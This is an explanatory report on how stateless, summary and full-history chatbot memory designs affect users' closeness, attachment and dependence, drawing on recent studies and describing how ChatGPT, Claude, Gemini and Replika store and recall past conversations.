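# How Chatbot Memory Affects Attachment and Dependence

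## What memory, closeness, attachment and dependence mean

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most chatbots now run on a large language model, which has learned from vast amounts of text and writes each reply by continuing the text it is given. People use chatbots for work and study, and many use them for company. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 UK adults and found that 33 per cent had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support within the past year. They had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT for this far more often than products like Replika, an app sold as a companion.

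Chatbots differ in what they remember from one conversation to the next. This may change how close a user feels to the chatbot and how hard it is to stop using it, and it affects how much private information the company stores. When a chatbot offers support, memory also affects continuity of care, in which each conversation builds on what the user and chatbot learned and agreed in earlier ones.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot on Monday that her mother is in hospital, and explains why she keeps putting off calling her brother. On Tuesday she opens the app again. A stateless chatbot starts every conversation with no information from earlier ones, so it could only ask what is on her mind. A chatbot with summary memory, which carries forward a condensed text or a list of facts, could ask how her mother is doing. One with full-history memory, which keeps past conversations whole and can load or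 search them, could ask whether she has called her brother yet and bring up the exact reason she gave for not calling.

The questions about the mother and the brother are memory references, moments when the chatbot visibly uses something the user said in an earlier conversation. Perceived memory is how far users feel the chatbot remembers them, which can differ from what the system stores. A full-history chatbot that never mentions the hospital will seem forgetful to her, while a stateless one with a warm enough manner may seem to know her well.

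Warmth can make a chatbot seem more personalised even when it has no memory of earlier conversations. In a four-week randomised trial, Kirk and colleagues altered a language model's internal activity to adjust its relationship-seeking behaviour (displays of personality, claimed feelings, signs of personal investment in the user). Among participants whose version had no access to their earlier conversations, the warmer models were rated 13.2 points more personalised than the colder ones. A survey that asks companion users whether their app remembers them and how fond of it they are may therefore find a link even if memory has no effect on fondness.

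### Four measures, and how they come apart

Closeness is the user's rating of how intimate or connected the relationship feels. Researchers can measure it by asking users how close they feel to the chatbot and to the people in their lives. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes a survey of this kind in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. ChatGPT users who were asked a similar question placed the chatbot below every human relationship.

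A parasocial bond is a one-sided relationship with a figure that cannot return it as a person would. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the idea in 1956 to describe how broadcast audiences relate to performers. In the 1980s, researchers devised a questionnaire that asks television news viewers, for example, whether they miss their favourite newscaster when he or she goes on vacation. Scholars disagree over whether the idea fits chatbots. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, describe two camps. One keeps the term, arguing that the system has no independent experience or agency. The other finds it too narrow, because a chatbot can answer the user, remember past exchanges and change the course of the conversation. Memory is part of the second camp's case, since a stateless companion is more like the newscaster than a full-history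 companion is.

From here on, attachment means a lasting bond in which the user seeks comfort from the chatbot and is distressed by separation. Kirk and colleagues asked participants every week how sad they felt when conversations ended. Since people may report their feelings inaccurately, the researchers added a behavioural test. At the end of the study, participants could spend some of their own time saying goodbye to the model, and 44 per cent did. They had reported much more separation distress than those who did not (65.6 points against 35.9). Some of the goodbyes were surely politeness. But people in the month-long study were about twice as likely to say goodbye as people in a study with a single conversation, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies.

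Dependence is wanting or relying on a chatbot in a way that persists without matching enjoyment or benefit, or that displaces other support. PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* describes a study in which a typical questionnaire item is about trying to cut back and failing.

A person could score high on one of these and low on another. A viewer can miss a newscaster without turning to the television for comfort after a bereavement. A student who cannot start an essay without ChatGPT depends on it but may feel nothing for it. Someone else might feel close to a companion app, talk to it on Sunday evenings and forget about it for the rest of the week. Hours of use are not enough to tell these apart either. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that the same amount of use can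 go with casual enjoyment, occasional reassurance or a central role in how a person manages distress.

Over the four weeks of the trial, separation distress rose by 1.92 points a week across all versions of the model, while perceived understanding, a rating of feeling connected and understood that comes near to closeness, fell by 1.70 points a week. Most of the rise in distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may reflect the approaching loss more than a slowly growing bond. Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking for the model and their wanting of it rose or fell. Both rose in 45.2 per cent of participants, and only liking rose in 13.8 per cent. The researchers were worried about the 23.0 per cent who came to want the model more while liking it less, which is close to the definition of dependence above. But they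 measured wanting with the same separation-distress rating, so the dependence result relies on the attachment measure, and it does not show that anyone's life had suffered.

Published scales mix the concepts even more. The AI Attachment Scale has 15 items, which its developers tested on 1,259 people across five studies. According to the editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, the items cover emotional closeness, social substitution (talking to AI in place of people) and normative regard (moral respect for the AI). By the definitions used here, the first is closeness and the second is a sign of dependence. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* finds that some dependence scales may combine emotional and practical dependence, while others ask about strong attachment and never measure dependence. Some symptoms could also indicate either attachment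 or dependence. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, another scoping review, describes users who feel "incomplete" when they cannot reach the AI, which researchers have interpreted as a sign of a deep emotional bond but which could equally be a sign of withdrawal.

Yan (2026) reviewed 51 publications on these subjects in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* and likewise concluded that the labels refer to different processes. So a finding that memory "increases attachment" means little until the reader has checked the questionnaire items used to measure it. Only 22 of the 51 publications reported original empirical research, and Yan rated the evidence in 16 of those as weaker.

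### Theories that predict an effect of memory

Most of the theory that researchers apply to chatbots comes from the study of relationships between people. Social penetration theory, which Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor set out in 1973, holds that two people grow close by telling each other more, at first about a wider range of harmless subjects and later about private ones. Each discloses more as long as the exchange seems worth the risks. This process needs a listener who remembers what was said. With a stateless chatbot, the user in the example has to explain the mother, the hospital and the brother again every evening before she can say anything new. If the theory also applies to chatbots, and the chatbot's manner stays constant, disclosures should grow more private from session to session under summary or full-history memory and level off early under a stateless design. The first session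 cannot test this, because there are no earlier sessions to remember.

Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver's 1988 model of intimacy gives the listener a larger role. In it, disclosure brings people closer when the listener's response makes the speaker feel understood, valued and cared for, which is now called perceived partner responsiveness. Memory would matter here as evidence of attention. If a user confides something about the hospital on Monday, a question about it on Tuesday shows that the chatbot took it in. Memory references should then increase closeness by making users feel understood, and memory should make no further difference among users who feel equally well understood. Stored text that never comes up in conversation should have no effect. A wrong reference, such as asking about the wrong relative, could easily do more damage than not mentioning the subject.

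The size of any such effect may vary considerably between people. Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026) surveyed 277 active users of AI companions to test whether loneliness predicts intimacy and whether that link depends on a user's age and insecurity in relationships. If memory has a stronger effect on lonely users than on others, an average across all users will not show the difference.

Parasocial theory gives the least reason to expect memory to matter. The performers Horton and Wohl described knew nothing about any individual viewer. Viewers came back night after night, remembered what they had seen, and in time caught allusions that a newcomer would miss, while the performer supplied a dependable character. Applied to chatbots, this implies that a bond will grow through repeated use of a chatbot without memory so long as its personality stays the same, and that adding memory will change little.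 But companion apps respond in real time and in a personalised way, which *Loneliness to consumption intention* suggests may strengthen the sense of reciprocity. If reciprocity is what strengthens the bond, a chatbot that remembers should create a stronger bond than one that is merely consistent.

Attachment theory concerns a bond with one particular figure. John Bowlby developed it to explain the tie between infants and their carers, and Mary Ainsworth and others extended it to adults. An equally competent stranger does not console a child who wants her father. Memory could make a chatbot irreplaceable in this way, and *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* observes that a technically comparable assistant may not feel like the same companion. An experimenter could test whether memory has this effect by replacing the chatbot overnight with a fresh copy of the same model that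 has the same manner but an empty memory. If so, users of the full-history version should be distressed, while users of a stateless version could not notice the change because they meet a fresh copy every day.

De Freitas notes that people whose attachment figures respond inconsistently may become anxious about the relationship and seek more reassurance. The theory therefore suggests that a chatbot that remembers a user's mother on Tuesday but not on Thursday might produce more clinging than one that never remembers anything.

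Caryl Rusbult's investment model, which dates from 1980, asks why people stay in relationships, including ones they no longer much enjoy. In simplified form:

commitment = satisfaction + investments − quality of alternatives

Investments are whatever a person has put into the relationship and would lose by leaving. Months of stored conversation count as an investment if the user cannot take them to another chatbot. If two groups enjoy a chatbot equally but only one has a long stored history, that group should stay more often when both are offered a slightly better rival. If its members could take the history with them, the difference should disappear, although attachment theory would predict some remaining reluctance because the rival is still a different figure. The model has some support in research on chatbots. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use* finds accounts of intimacy,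 investment and expectations of continuity. The model also ties memory to dependence more directly than the other theories do, because its formula allows commitment to stay high while satisfaction falls.

An old observation about travellers counts against all this. People tell a stranger on a train things they have never told their families, because the stranger will get off and not bring the matter up again. Georg Simmel noted in 1908 that people confide in strangers, and in the 1970s the psychologist Zick Rubin studied disclosure to strangers in airport departure lounges. By this reasoning, forgetting makes it safe to confide, so the user in the example would say more to a stateless chatbot, especially about anything she is ashamed of. She might become guarded once the chatbot's question on Tuesday reminded her that it had stored Monday's conversation.

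Namvarpour and colleagues describe a related finding, reduced interpersonal exposure, in which people may sense less risk of judgement when they confide in a computer than in a person. As they point out, this concerns how exposed people feel and has no bearing on how safe the transcript is.

The stranger effect and social penetration theory can both be true. People may share their most shameful secret sooner with a listener who forgets, but reveal more over many conversations to one who remembers. A one-session experiment can therefore favour the stranger effect because it ends before the later disclosures would happen. Either effect may also be hard to detect if people are already comfortable sharing with chatbots. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, comfort with sharing personal information averaged 68.2 points across all versions of the model, while the other attachment measures averaged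 between 41.9 and 49.5. People seem ready to open up to almost any chatbot, although comfort ratings don't measure what they actually told it.

### The dispute over the word "attachment"

Both sides start from the same four markers of an attachment relationship. A person wants to stay near the attachment figure (proximity maintenance), suffers when parted from it (separation distress), turns to it for comfort in trouble (a safe haven) and draws from it the confidence to explore (a secure base). The two sides disagree about whether anyone has shown these markers in chatbot users.

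De Freitas argues that all four appear. For proximity, he cites the closeness survey described above and interviews with 14 Replika users, who talked to the app daily, some keeping it open while they worked. For separation distress, he cites, among other things, a survey that asked Replika users to imagine losing their companion and other things they were fond of. They did not expect losing the companion to disappoint them noticeably more than losing a favourite brand or car, but they expected to mourn it more than any other technology, and to mourn only a pet more. For the safe haven, he cites experiments in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness better than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as well as talking to a human stranger. The secure base has the least evidence, as De Freitas acknowledges. He cites a six-week study in which students who used a wellness companion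 came to feel more connected to their university, and a survey in which 18 per cent of teenagers used AI companions to practise social interactions.

Onour Impram of Marmara University and Attila Szabo of Széchenyi István University led a critical narrative review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* that reached the opposite conclusion. According to Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, the team examined 12 original studies of robots and chatbots and found that they do not show either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They argue that involvement with such systems spans a wide spectrum, with no single path from warm feelings to disorder. They also object to grouping physical robots, scripted chatbots and language models together, since each creates different conditions for a bond.

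One of the 12, a survey of students who used Replika, found that 90 percent were lonely and that 90 percent felt moderate to high social support from the app. Neither figure measures whether the students sought Replika out when they were upset, or how they reacted when it was unavailable.

The review also has weaknesses. The records of the first literature search were lost, so the team checked each included study against published records. They do not claim that the resulting set, which covers work up to 2025, is complete. The finding that 12 studies do not demonstrate attachment also does not show that attachment is absent, particularly if few of those studies were designed to test for the four markers.

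In *Rethinking human-AI "attachment" in family systems*, a reply to an earlier article by McDaniel and colleagues, Guler, Coskun and colleagues (2026) offer other explanations for behaviour that looks like attachment, including habit and the tendency to see human qualities in machines. Habit explains the evidence on proximity fairly well. Somebody who opens an app every lunchtime may do so out of habit, as other people do a crossword, and feeling close to a companion is different from seeking it out. The evidence on the safe haven is also incomplete. If a conversation with a human stranger relieves loneliness about as well, then relief of that size can't show attachment, because nobody is attached to a stranger. The survey on mourning is harder to explain, since habit alone would lead us to expect disappointment, and mourning is what distinguished the companion from other technologies. However,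 the respondents were current users predicting how they would feel about an imagined loss.

The disagreement is partly about how many markers a bond must show to count as attachment. The theory paper *Human-AI attachment* describes researchers who count a bond as robust attachment when a person seeks the AI while upset, is markedly distressed by separation and consistently finds safety or comfort in it. That standard leaves out the secure base, the marker on which De Freitas's case is weakest, and chatbot users could meet it much more easily. The definition of attachment adopted above is similarly modest, so one can ask whether memory increases comfort-seeking and separation distress without first proving that a chatbot can do everything for an adult that a parent does for a child.

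The sceptics have a stronger case about addiction. *People are not becoming "AIholic"* counts at least four scales of ChatGPT addiction, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorder. It argues that the label requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and impaired functioning, and that research on problematic chatbot use has not provided it. Researchers who worry about dependence have become similarly careful. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* measures signs such as loss of control, distress resembling withdrawal and continued use despite harm, but warns against treating the resulting score as a diagnosis. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss*, a systematic review, also concludes that the evidence does not establish a clinical disorder among users of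 companion AI. This report uses "dependence" to mean a pattern of behaviour and feeling, which can be worth preventing even if it is not an illness.

The role of memory in attachment to chatbots remains open. De Freitas compares AI companions with objects, celebrities, pets and people on seven features that he thinks intensify attachment and caregiving, among them availability, apparent empathy and a non-judgemental manner. Memory is not one of the seven, but it contributes indirectly through the personalisation that helps a chatbot seem empathetic. He mentions it directly only once, when discussing a study in which daily texting with a companion reduced loneliness less than texting with a human peer. He notes that it is unclear whether the chatbot kept any memory between sessions. He also lists personalisation and repeated interaction among the ways an experimenter might strengthen a user's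 attachment. Namvarpour and colleagues treat memory separately, as one of three sources of the sense that a chatbot reciprocates: it responds in the moment, it shares a past with the user, and it seems to be somebody. A chatbot that keeps no memory between sessions can still provide the first and third.

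## How stateless, summary and full-history chatbots work

A language model keeps nothing from one reply to the next, even within a single conversation. Training sets its internal numbers, and chatting with it does not change them. For each reply, the app sends the model a block of text, and the model writes a continuation. When a user sends her tenth message, the app also sends the first nine and the replies to them, because the model has no other record of them.

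When a chatbot recalls something from last week, it is using text that the company stored outside the model and put back into the context window, the limited amount of text a model can read when it writes a reply. Users can move this stored text between chatbots by hand. In March 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, made it easier for new users to bring in their histories from ChatGPT and other rivals, with what Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026) describes as a simple copy-and-paste technique.

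To compare the designs, suppose a user has talked to a chatbot every day for 60 days. Each conversation is 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), or about 1,500 words. On Monday, in session 58, she writes "my sister's operation is on Thursday". On Thursday, she opens session 61 with "I can't concentrate on anything today". A friend who had heard about the operation would understand why.

### Stateless chatbots

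A stateless app sends the model its standing instructions and the current conversation, but no text from the earlier 60. The chatbot will probably ask what is on her mind or offer tips on concentration. The app may well have kept Monday's transcript, and may display it in a sidebar where she can reread her remark, but the model never receives it.

A chatbot without memory can still make unfounded guesses about the user. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) used a language model to simulate 300 users, who each held 80 conversations with a support chatbot built on another language model. When the chatbot had no access to earlier sessions, 10.9 per cent of its responses mentioned or assumed a personal attribute of the user without any basis in the text it had. With memory, the figure was 7.1 per cent. The chatbot without memory also asked more open questions, which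 is a better way to handle missing information than guessing.

A single long conversation can exceed the context window. Since 24 November 2025, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Claude has summarised a chat's earlier messages when the chat approaches this limit. A user who stays in one conversation to avoid being forgotten may therefore still end up with summary memory.

### Summaries and fact lists

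The simplest summary design adds a note after every session. The app gives the finished transcript to a language model, asks for a summary and attaches the result to the end of a file. Kaneko and colleagues write this as

m_s = m_{s−1} ⊕ σ(τ_s)

where τ_s is the transcript of session s, σ(τ_s) is its summary, m_s is the memory after that session and ⊕ means joining the new text to the old without changing it. They took the method from MemoryBank, a system that Wanjun Zhong and colleagues published in 2024. (MemoryBank itself also lets stored memories fade over time unless a conversation calls them up again.) At the start of the next session the model reads the whole file. If each summary is 100 tokens long, the user in the example begins session 61 with 6,000 tokens of notes, a twentieth of what she and the chatbot actually wrote.

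The summariser has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what will matter. It has about 75 words for Monday's conversation. If most of that conversation concerned a quarrel at work, the note might be "User is tense about her manager and has some family worries", which leaves the chatbot with no record of the operation. A better note, "Sister has an operation on Thursday", lets the chatbot ask about it at once, provided the app has dated the note. Without a date, the note will always seem to refer to the coming week. If the hospital postpones the operation, this design can only add a second line, leaving the first unchanged.

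Summaries can also contain things the user never said. Suppose a chatbot asks a user whether she is nervous about her sister's heart surgery. The surgery is actually on her sister's knee, but the user doesn't correct the mistake and replies that she has hardly slept. The summariser may then record heart surgery as a fact. In their simulations, Kaneko and colleagues found summaries that included details the chatbot had introduced and the user had not corrected, although the summariser was instructed to record only what the user said. Few of the details the chatbot carried forward were wrong, so this seems to be an occasional failure, but wrong details tended to stay once they were recorded. Real people may behave similarly. The eight participants in a small pilot left most such details uncorrected, but the researchers had asked them not to state their personal attributes, which must have made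 silence more likely.

Other systems keep one profile or list of facts. A model reads the old version and the new conversation, then writes an updated version during the chat, just after it or in a nightly batch. If an operation moves to the following week, for example, the new date can replace the old one. *Understanding the Impact of Long-Term Memory on Self-Disclosure* (Jo, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) studied CareCall, a South Korean telephone check-in service that stores and updates short sentences on a handful of topics in this way. The app can also cap the profile's length, so a profile limited to 500 tokens stays within that limit whether the user has had 60 sessions or 600.

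The drawback is that every rewrite can lose details. Suppose, for illustration, that each line has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each rewrite. A line written after Monday's session must survive two more rewrites to be there on Thursday, which gives it about a 90 per cent chance. A line from the first session must survive 59, so its chance is about 5 per cent unless the user repeats the detail. A competent system will preserve her name more reliably than her opinion of a film, so real losses vary more than this example suggests. But old details that seemed minor at the time are the most likely to disappear, and recalling one of them may have been what would have shown her that the chatbot had been paying attention.

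Stale facts are the other common problem. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a company post about ChatGPT's memory, gives the example of someone who asks for a dinner recommendation while in Singapore, flies home, and later asks for a take-out place that is still open. ChatGPT replies with restaurants in Singapore. OpenAI addresses this with a background process that changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the date has passed.

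That fixes the tense by assuming that the trip took place. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), a Google paper about connecting its Gemini chatbot to users' email, photos and other data, lists a similar error among the system's known faults. The model often treats a booking or purchase as a completed event and misses the later cancellation. A rewritten profile could likewise record that the sister "had" her operation when the hospital had sent her home without operating. The paper also describes the model confusing a relative's tastes with the user's own, and suggesting an anniversary dinner with a former partner. A mix-up between relative and user could happen here too. If the summary drops the word "sister" from the note about Thursday's operation, the chatbot might wish the user a quick recovery.

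### Whole histories, loaded or searched

An app can also keep every transcript and load them all without summarising them. For session 61, that means 60 × 2,000 = 120,000 tokens of old conversation. Monday's remark is included word for word, but the model still has to infer from the dates that "Thursday" means today and that this might explain the trouble concentrating. The transcripts also include plans she has dropped and opinions she has changed, so the model has to sort the current from the outdated each time.

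In 2024, Jo and colleagues considered loading the entire history infeasible for long-term use because context windows were too small. Windows have since grown. Venkatachary gives Gemini 3's as one million tokens, which the user in the example would need 500 days to fill. A typical user's emails and photos take up much more space than their chatbot conversations, and Venkatachary says they exceed the window by orders of magnitude.

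Even when the history fits, using it is expensive because the app has to resend it for every reply. Ten replies in one session would mean sending 1.2 million tokens of old conversation, compared with 60,000 for the appended summaries. Companies can reduce this cost by reusing computation on text that has not changed.

Retrieval is the cheaper way to use a whole history. The app searches the stored text for the passages most relevant to the current message and adds only those to the context window. In a typical version, it first cuts the history into passages, here 600 of them at 200 tokens each. A separate model turns every passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When the user sends a message, the app converts that as well and compares it with each passage, commonly by the cosine of the angle between the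 two lists:

similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

Here q is the embedding of the message and p is the embedding of a passage. The app then adds the five highest-scoring passages, which total 1,000 tokens, to the context window.

Retrieved text is exact, unlike a summary, but the app has to find it first. "I can't concentrate on anything today" resembles her complaints from previous weeks about being distracted at work much more than it resembles her remark about her sister's operation. The five retrieved passages will probably all be those complaints, so the chatbot may suggest closing her email. If she had written "I'm waiting to hear from the hospital", the search would very likely have found the remark about the operation.

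Newer systems reduce this problem by letting the model write its own searches. A search for events planned for this week would find the operation even though her message doesn't mention it, provided the model runs that search. Retrieval also works poorly for questions about a whole history. To tell her whether she has been sleeping worse since the spring, a chatbot would need dozens of conversations, and five passages may give a badly skewed impression. Venkatachary reports a similar failure in Gemini, which might use only a fraction of last month's activities when asked to summarize them.

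The table gives the amount of old text that enters the window under each design, leaving out the current conversation and the app's instructions.

| Design | Tokens after n sessions | After 60 sessions | After 600 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Summaries appended | 100 × n | 6,000 | 60,000 |
| Profile rewritten in place | at most 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Whole history loaded | 2,000 × n | 120,000 | 1,200,000 |
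| Whole history searched | 5 × 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

More tokens do not guarantee better recall. A 500-token profile with a line about the operation will help the user more on Thursday than 1,000 tokens of retrieved complaints about the office. Even when the remark is in the context window, whether the chatbot brings it up depends on the model and its instructions.

### How current products remember

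ChatGPT's memory began as a list of saved facts, which OpenAI says it launched in April 2024. The chatbot added to the list during conversations, but generally needed a strong cue, such as the word "remember". On 10 April 2025, *ChatGPT can now reference all past conversations* (2025) announced on OpenAI's community forum that replies could also draw on past chats. This relied on the first version of a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming, which reads across many conversations and writes a summary of what it judges worth keeping. A stronger version began reaching paying users in the United States in June 2026; iClarified's *OpenAI Launches Dreaming V3 Memory System for ChatGPT* (2026) covered it on 4 June. OpenAI concedes that before this version, dreaming was not good enough to work without the saved list.

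According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, factual recall in OpenAI's own tests rose from 67.9 per cent in 2025 to 82.8 per cent in 2026, and long-term accuracy rose from 52.2 to 75.1 per cent. These are large improvements, but people would soon notice if a companion misremembered a quarter of what had changed in their lives.

The phrase "all past conversations" suggests full-history memory, and ChatGPT does keep past chats whole unless the user deletes them. But OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, describes a summary that the system continually updates, and includes the caveat that memory does not retain every detail of every conversation. ChatGPT looks for relevant context only when this is likely to improve a response. So Monday's remark would reach Thursday's reply if it was in the summary, or if a complaint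 about concentration led the system to look for context.

Claude's memory developed in the opposite order, starting with search. From 11 August 2025, some paying users could ask Claude to find things in their old chats. An Anthropic spokesperson told BGR (*Claude AI Can Now Search And Reference Past Conversations*) that Claude would search only when instructed to and would not build a profile of the user. On 11 September, Claude began generating a memory summary for customers on team plans. Anthropic extended this to individual subscribers from 23 October and to free users on 2 March 2026. The system rewrote the summary every 24 hours, so a new conversation might not reflect what a user had said earlier that day.

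On 10 July 2026 Anthropic replaced the daily summary with separate entries that Claude reads and updates during conversations. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that users can read and edit these entries by topic, and that paying users can still have Claude search their past chats. By default, Claude does not save sensitive subjects such as health. It might therefore never save an entry about the sister's operation, but a search could still find it in Monday's transcript.

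Like ChatGPT's memory, Google Gemini's began with facts that the user types in or asks it to save, such as "Remember that I don't own a car" (Google, *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*). On 13 August 2025, Gemini began learning automatically from past chats in selected countries (9to5Google, 2025). The setting was on by default, according to Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*. Free users everywhere except Europe began to get the feature in February 2026 (9to5Google, 2026). By June it had spread to spoken conversations, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini Live can now access your past chats Memory, Connected Apps info* (2026), which was based on a change to a support page.

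Since January 2026, Gemini has also been able to use data from other Google products if the user connects them. It could then find the operation in her calendar even if she had never mentioned it in a chat, though she might not take that as attentiveness. In November 2026, Google added a page where users can see what Gemini has stored about them, sorted by categories such as relationships and work, with a history of changes. The page is officially for adult subscribers in the United States, but Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, found it working on a free account elsewhere.

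Replika was an early companion app with automatic memory. Jo and colleagues described it in 2024 as a rare commercial chatbot designed to store users' names, hobbies and preferences and refer back to them without being told to. They also cited a 2023 study in which Replika often failed to remember important information despite its advertised "memory bank". Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, involved users more directly in managing memory. By 2025, they could pin messages and write a short note of facts for a character to refer to.

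### Temporary chats and mixed designs

ChatGPT and Gemini offer temporary chats, and Claude offers incognito chats, all of which are meant to leave no trace in memory. These chats may not be stateless, because an app can stop writing to memory while still reading from it.

ChatGPT's temporary chats originally neither used existing memories nor added to them, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. Users now choose, before starting a temporary chat, whether it may use existing memories, but it never adds to them. In a temporary chat on Thursday, ChatGPT could use a saved memory of someone's operation, but it would not bring up the next day what they confided in that chat. Even with personalisation off, OpenAI may use limited context from elsewhere in rare, high-risk situations.

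Gemini users can turn off personalisation for a single chat. The replies then ignore their past chats, but Google notes that Gemini still saves the conversation and can use it to personalise a later one. Gemini's temporary chats do not shape later replies, and Google keeps them for up to 72 hours. Claude does not save incognito chats to the user's chat history or to its memory, and its later searches of past chats exclude them. Researchers who ask people in a survey whether they use temporary chats will therefore learn little about whether the chatbot was using its memory of them at the time.

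The line between summary and full-history memory is also blurry. ChatGPT combines a rewritten summary with access to past chats, and keeps the older fact list as an option for some users. Claude keeps topic entries for everyone but searches past chats only for subscribers, so two people using the same model can have different kinds of memory. Claude's memory has also changed over time. Someone who subscribed throughout 2025 and 2026 would have started with a stateless chatbot, then had one that searched on request, then one with a daily summary and finally one with entries it updated as they talked. If a study reports only that its participants used Claude, readers cannot tell what kind of memory the chatbot had.

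The three designs are better treated as regions on a scale, according to how much of the past can reach the context window and how close it stays to what the user said. Research systems also spread across this scale. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (Sumida, Saeki and colleagues, 2026), 24 students talked with a voice agent called InteLLA in ten daily sessions of about five minutes. InteLLA retrieves fragments of old conversations at every turn, appends a summary after each session, and opens every session but the first with a remark generated from the previous one. Because all the students used this combination, a student who felt remembered could have been responding to a well-chosen fragment halfway through the conversation or only to the opening remark.

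## Experiments on how a chatbot presents and uses its memory

A company that builds a chatbot decides what the chatbot stores about each user, what it tells users about its memory, and when and how it brings up something they said before. Two apps could keep identical transcripts and still feel quite different if one introduces itself as a friend who will remember everything and the other never mentions past conversations. Some researchers have varied how a chatbot presents its memory while storing the same information about everyone. Others have given language models stored facts about a user and examined how those facts changed the replies.

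### A promise to forget

Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, tested whether the stranger-on-a-train effect extends to chatbots. They recruited 127 people in the United States for two short conversations about a day apart. For 63 of them, the chatbot introduced itself as a friendly stranger that would not remember what they shared, and so could stay free of judgement. For the other 64, it introduced itself as a friendly companion that would remember, and so get to know them better. Both groups answered the same questions, which were emotional in one conversation (loneliness and broken relationships) and factual in the other (films, music and cooking). The researchers randomised the order of the conversations.

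The researchers logged every message in both groups, including those exchanged with the "stranger". They did this to fix technical faults and count words, and did not read the messages. The experiment therefore tested how memory was framed and cannot show the effect of storage itself. However, the companion displayed the first conversation on screen above the second, so its users could see that it had kept the conversation as promised.

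When the emotional questions came first, people felt more comfortable answering the stranger than the companion. Their average comfort was 5.92 out of 7 with the stranger and 5.20 with the companion (95 per cent confidence interval for the difference, 0.14 to 1.31), a moderate effect of about 0.6 standard deviations. When the emotional questions came a day after a harmless chat about hobbies, the averages were 6.04 and 5.87, and the difference was not statistically significant.

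Among people who started with the factual questions, the companion's users also enjoyed the second conversation more than the stranger's users did (5.70 against 4.77), and they were more eager to keep talking after both conversations. The gap in eagerness was already about one point after the first conversation (5.48 against 4.43), when the companion had no earlier session to remember, so its introduction alone seems to have been enough to produce that gap.

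Social penetration theory would predict this order effect, since people who expect a listener to remember them tend to start with safe subjects. One participant in the companion group said that starting with books and music had made it easier to open up the next day. Another, who got the emotional questions first, said they would have been more willing to share if the companion had started with less personal ones.

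Closeness followed a different pattern, rising from 2.60 to 2.89 between the two conversations. It increased for both the stranger's users and the companion's. The companion's users gave somewhat higher ratings throughout, but Cox and colleagues report no significant difference between the framings. Users felt closer after a second conversation even when the chatbot claimed never to have met them, so an effect of repeated use could easily be mistaken for an effect of memory.

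The experiment also did not establish that people revealed more to the stranger. In the emotional conversation, they wrote an average of 86 words to the stranger and 73 to the companion, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.10), and nobody assessed how private the answers were. The framings differed in more than memory, because "companion" invites a relationship and "stranger" does not, so some of the effect may be due to relationship-seeking behaviour. Without a third group, whose chatbot made no claims about itself, it is unclear whether the stranger put people at ease or the companion made them wary. The researchers also compared several pairs of conditions on six outcomes, so the main results, with p-values between 0.016 and 0.036, need replication.

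### Quoting, paraphrasing or staying vague

*Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions* (Cox, Lee and Ooi, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which 169 people talked to a chatbot about dental flossing once a week for three weeks. One version of the chatbot quoted the previous week's answers word for word ("Last week you said 'My teeth sometimes hurt when I floss'"). Another paraphrased them ("Last week you said that your teeth hurt"). The control version mentioned the previous discussion only in general terms. The researchers kept everyone's answers, so the groups differed only in the memory references they saw.

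Participants rated both chatbots that made specific references as more engaged in the conversation and more intelligent than the vague one. The clearest difference was in how engaged the paraphrasing chatbot seemed (p = 0.002). But participants were no more eager to keep using these chatbots and didn't write longer answers to them.

Alongside this benefit, the researchers found a modest privacy drawback. The quoting chatbot did significantly worse than the control on one of six privacy questions, about whether it was collecting too much personal information (p = 0.023). Three other comparisons went in the same direction but were not significant. With six questions and three versions to compare, one result at that level could be due to chance. The average answer to every privacy question was also below the midpoint, so most people were not very worried, perhaps because flossing is not a sensitive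 topic.

Interviews with 15 of the participants make the trade-off more believable. One who had seen the quoting version called it "unnerving" that the chatbot remembered, and another was embarrassed to be reminded of never flossing. Several said their surprise wore off. The vague control version also put people off. Some of its users simplified what they wrote because they doubted that the chatbot would understand, and one felt that their answers made no difference to it. When the interviewer described all three versions, ten people preferred paraphrases, five preferred quotations, and everybody ranked the vague version last.

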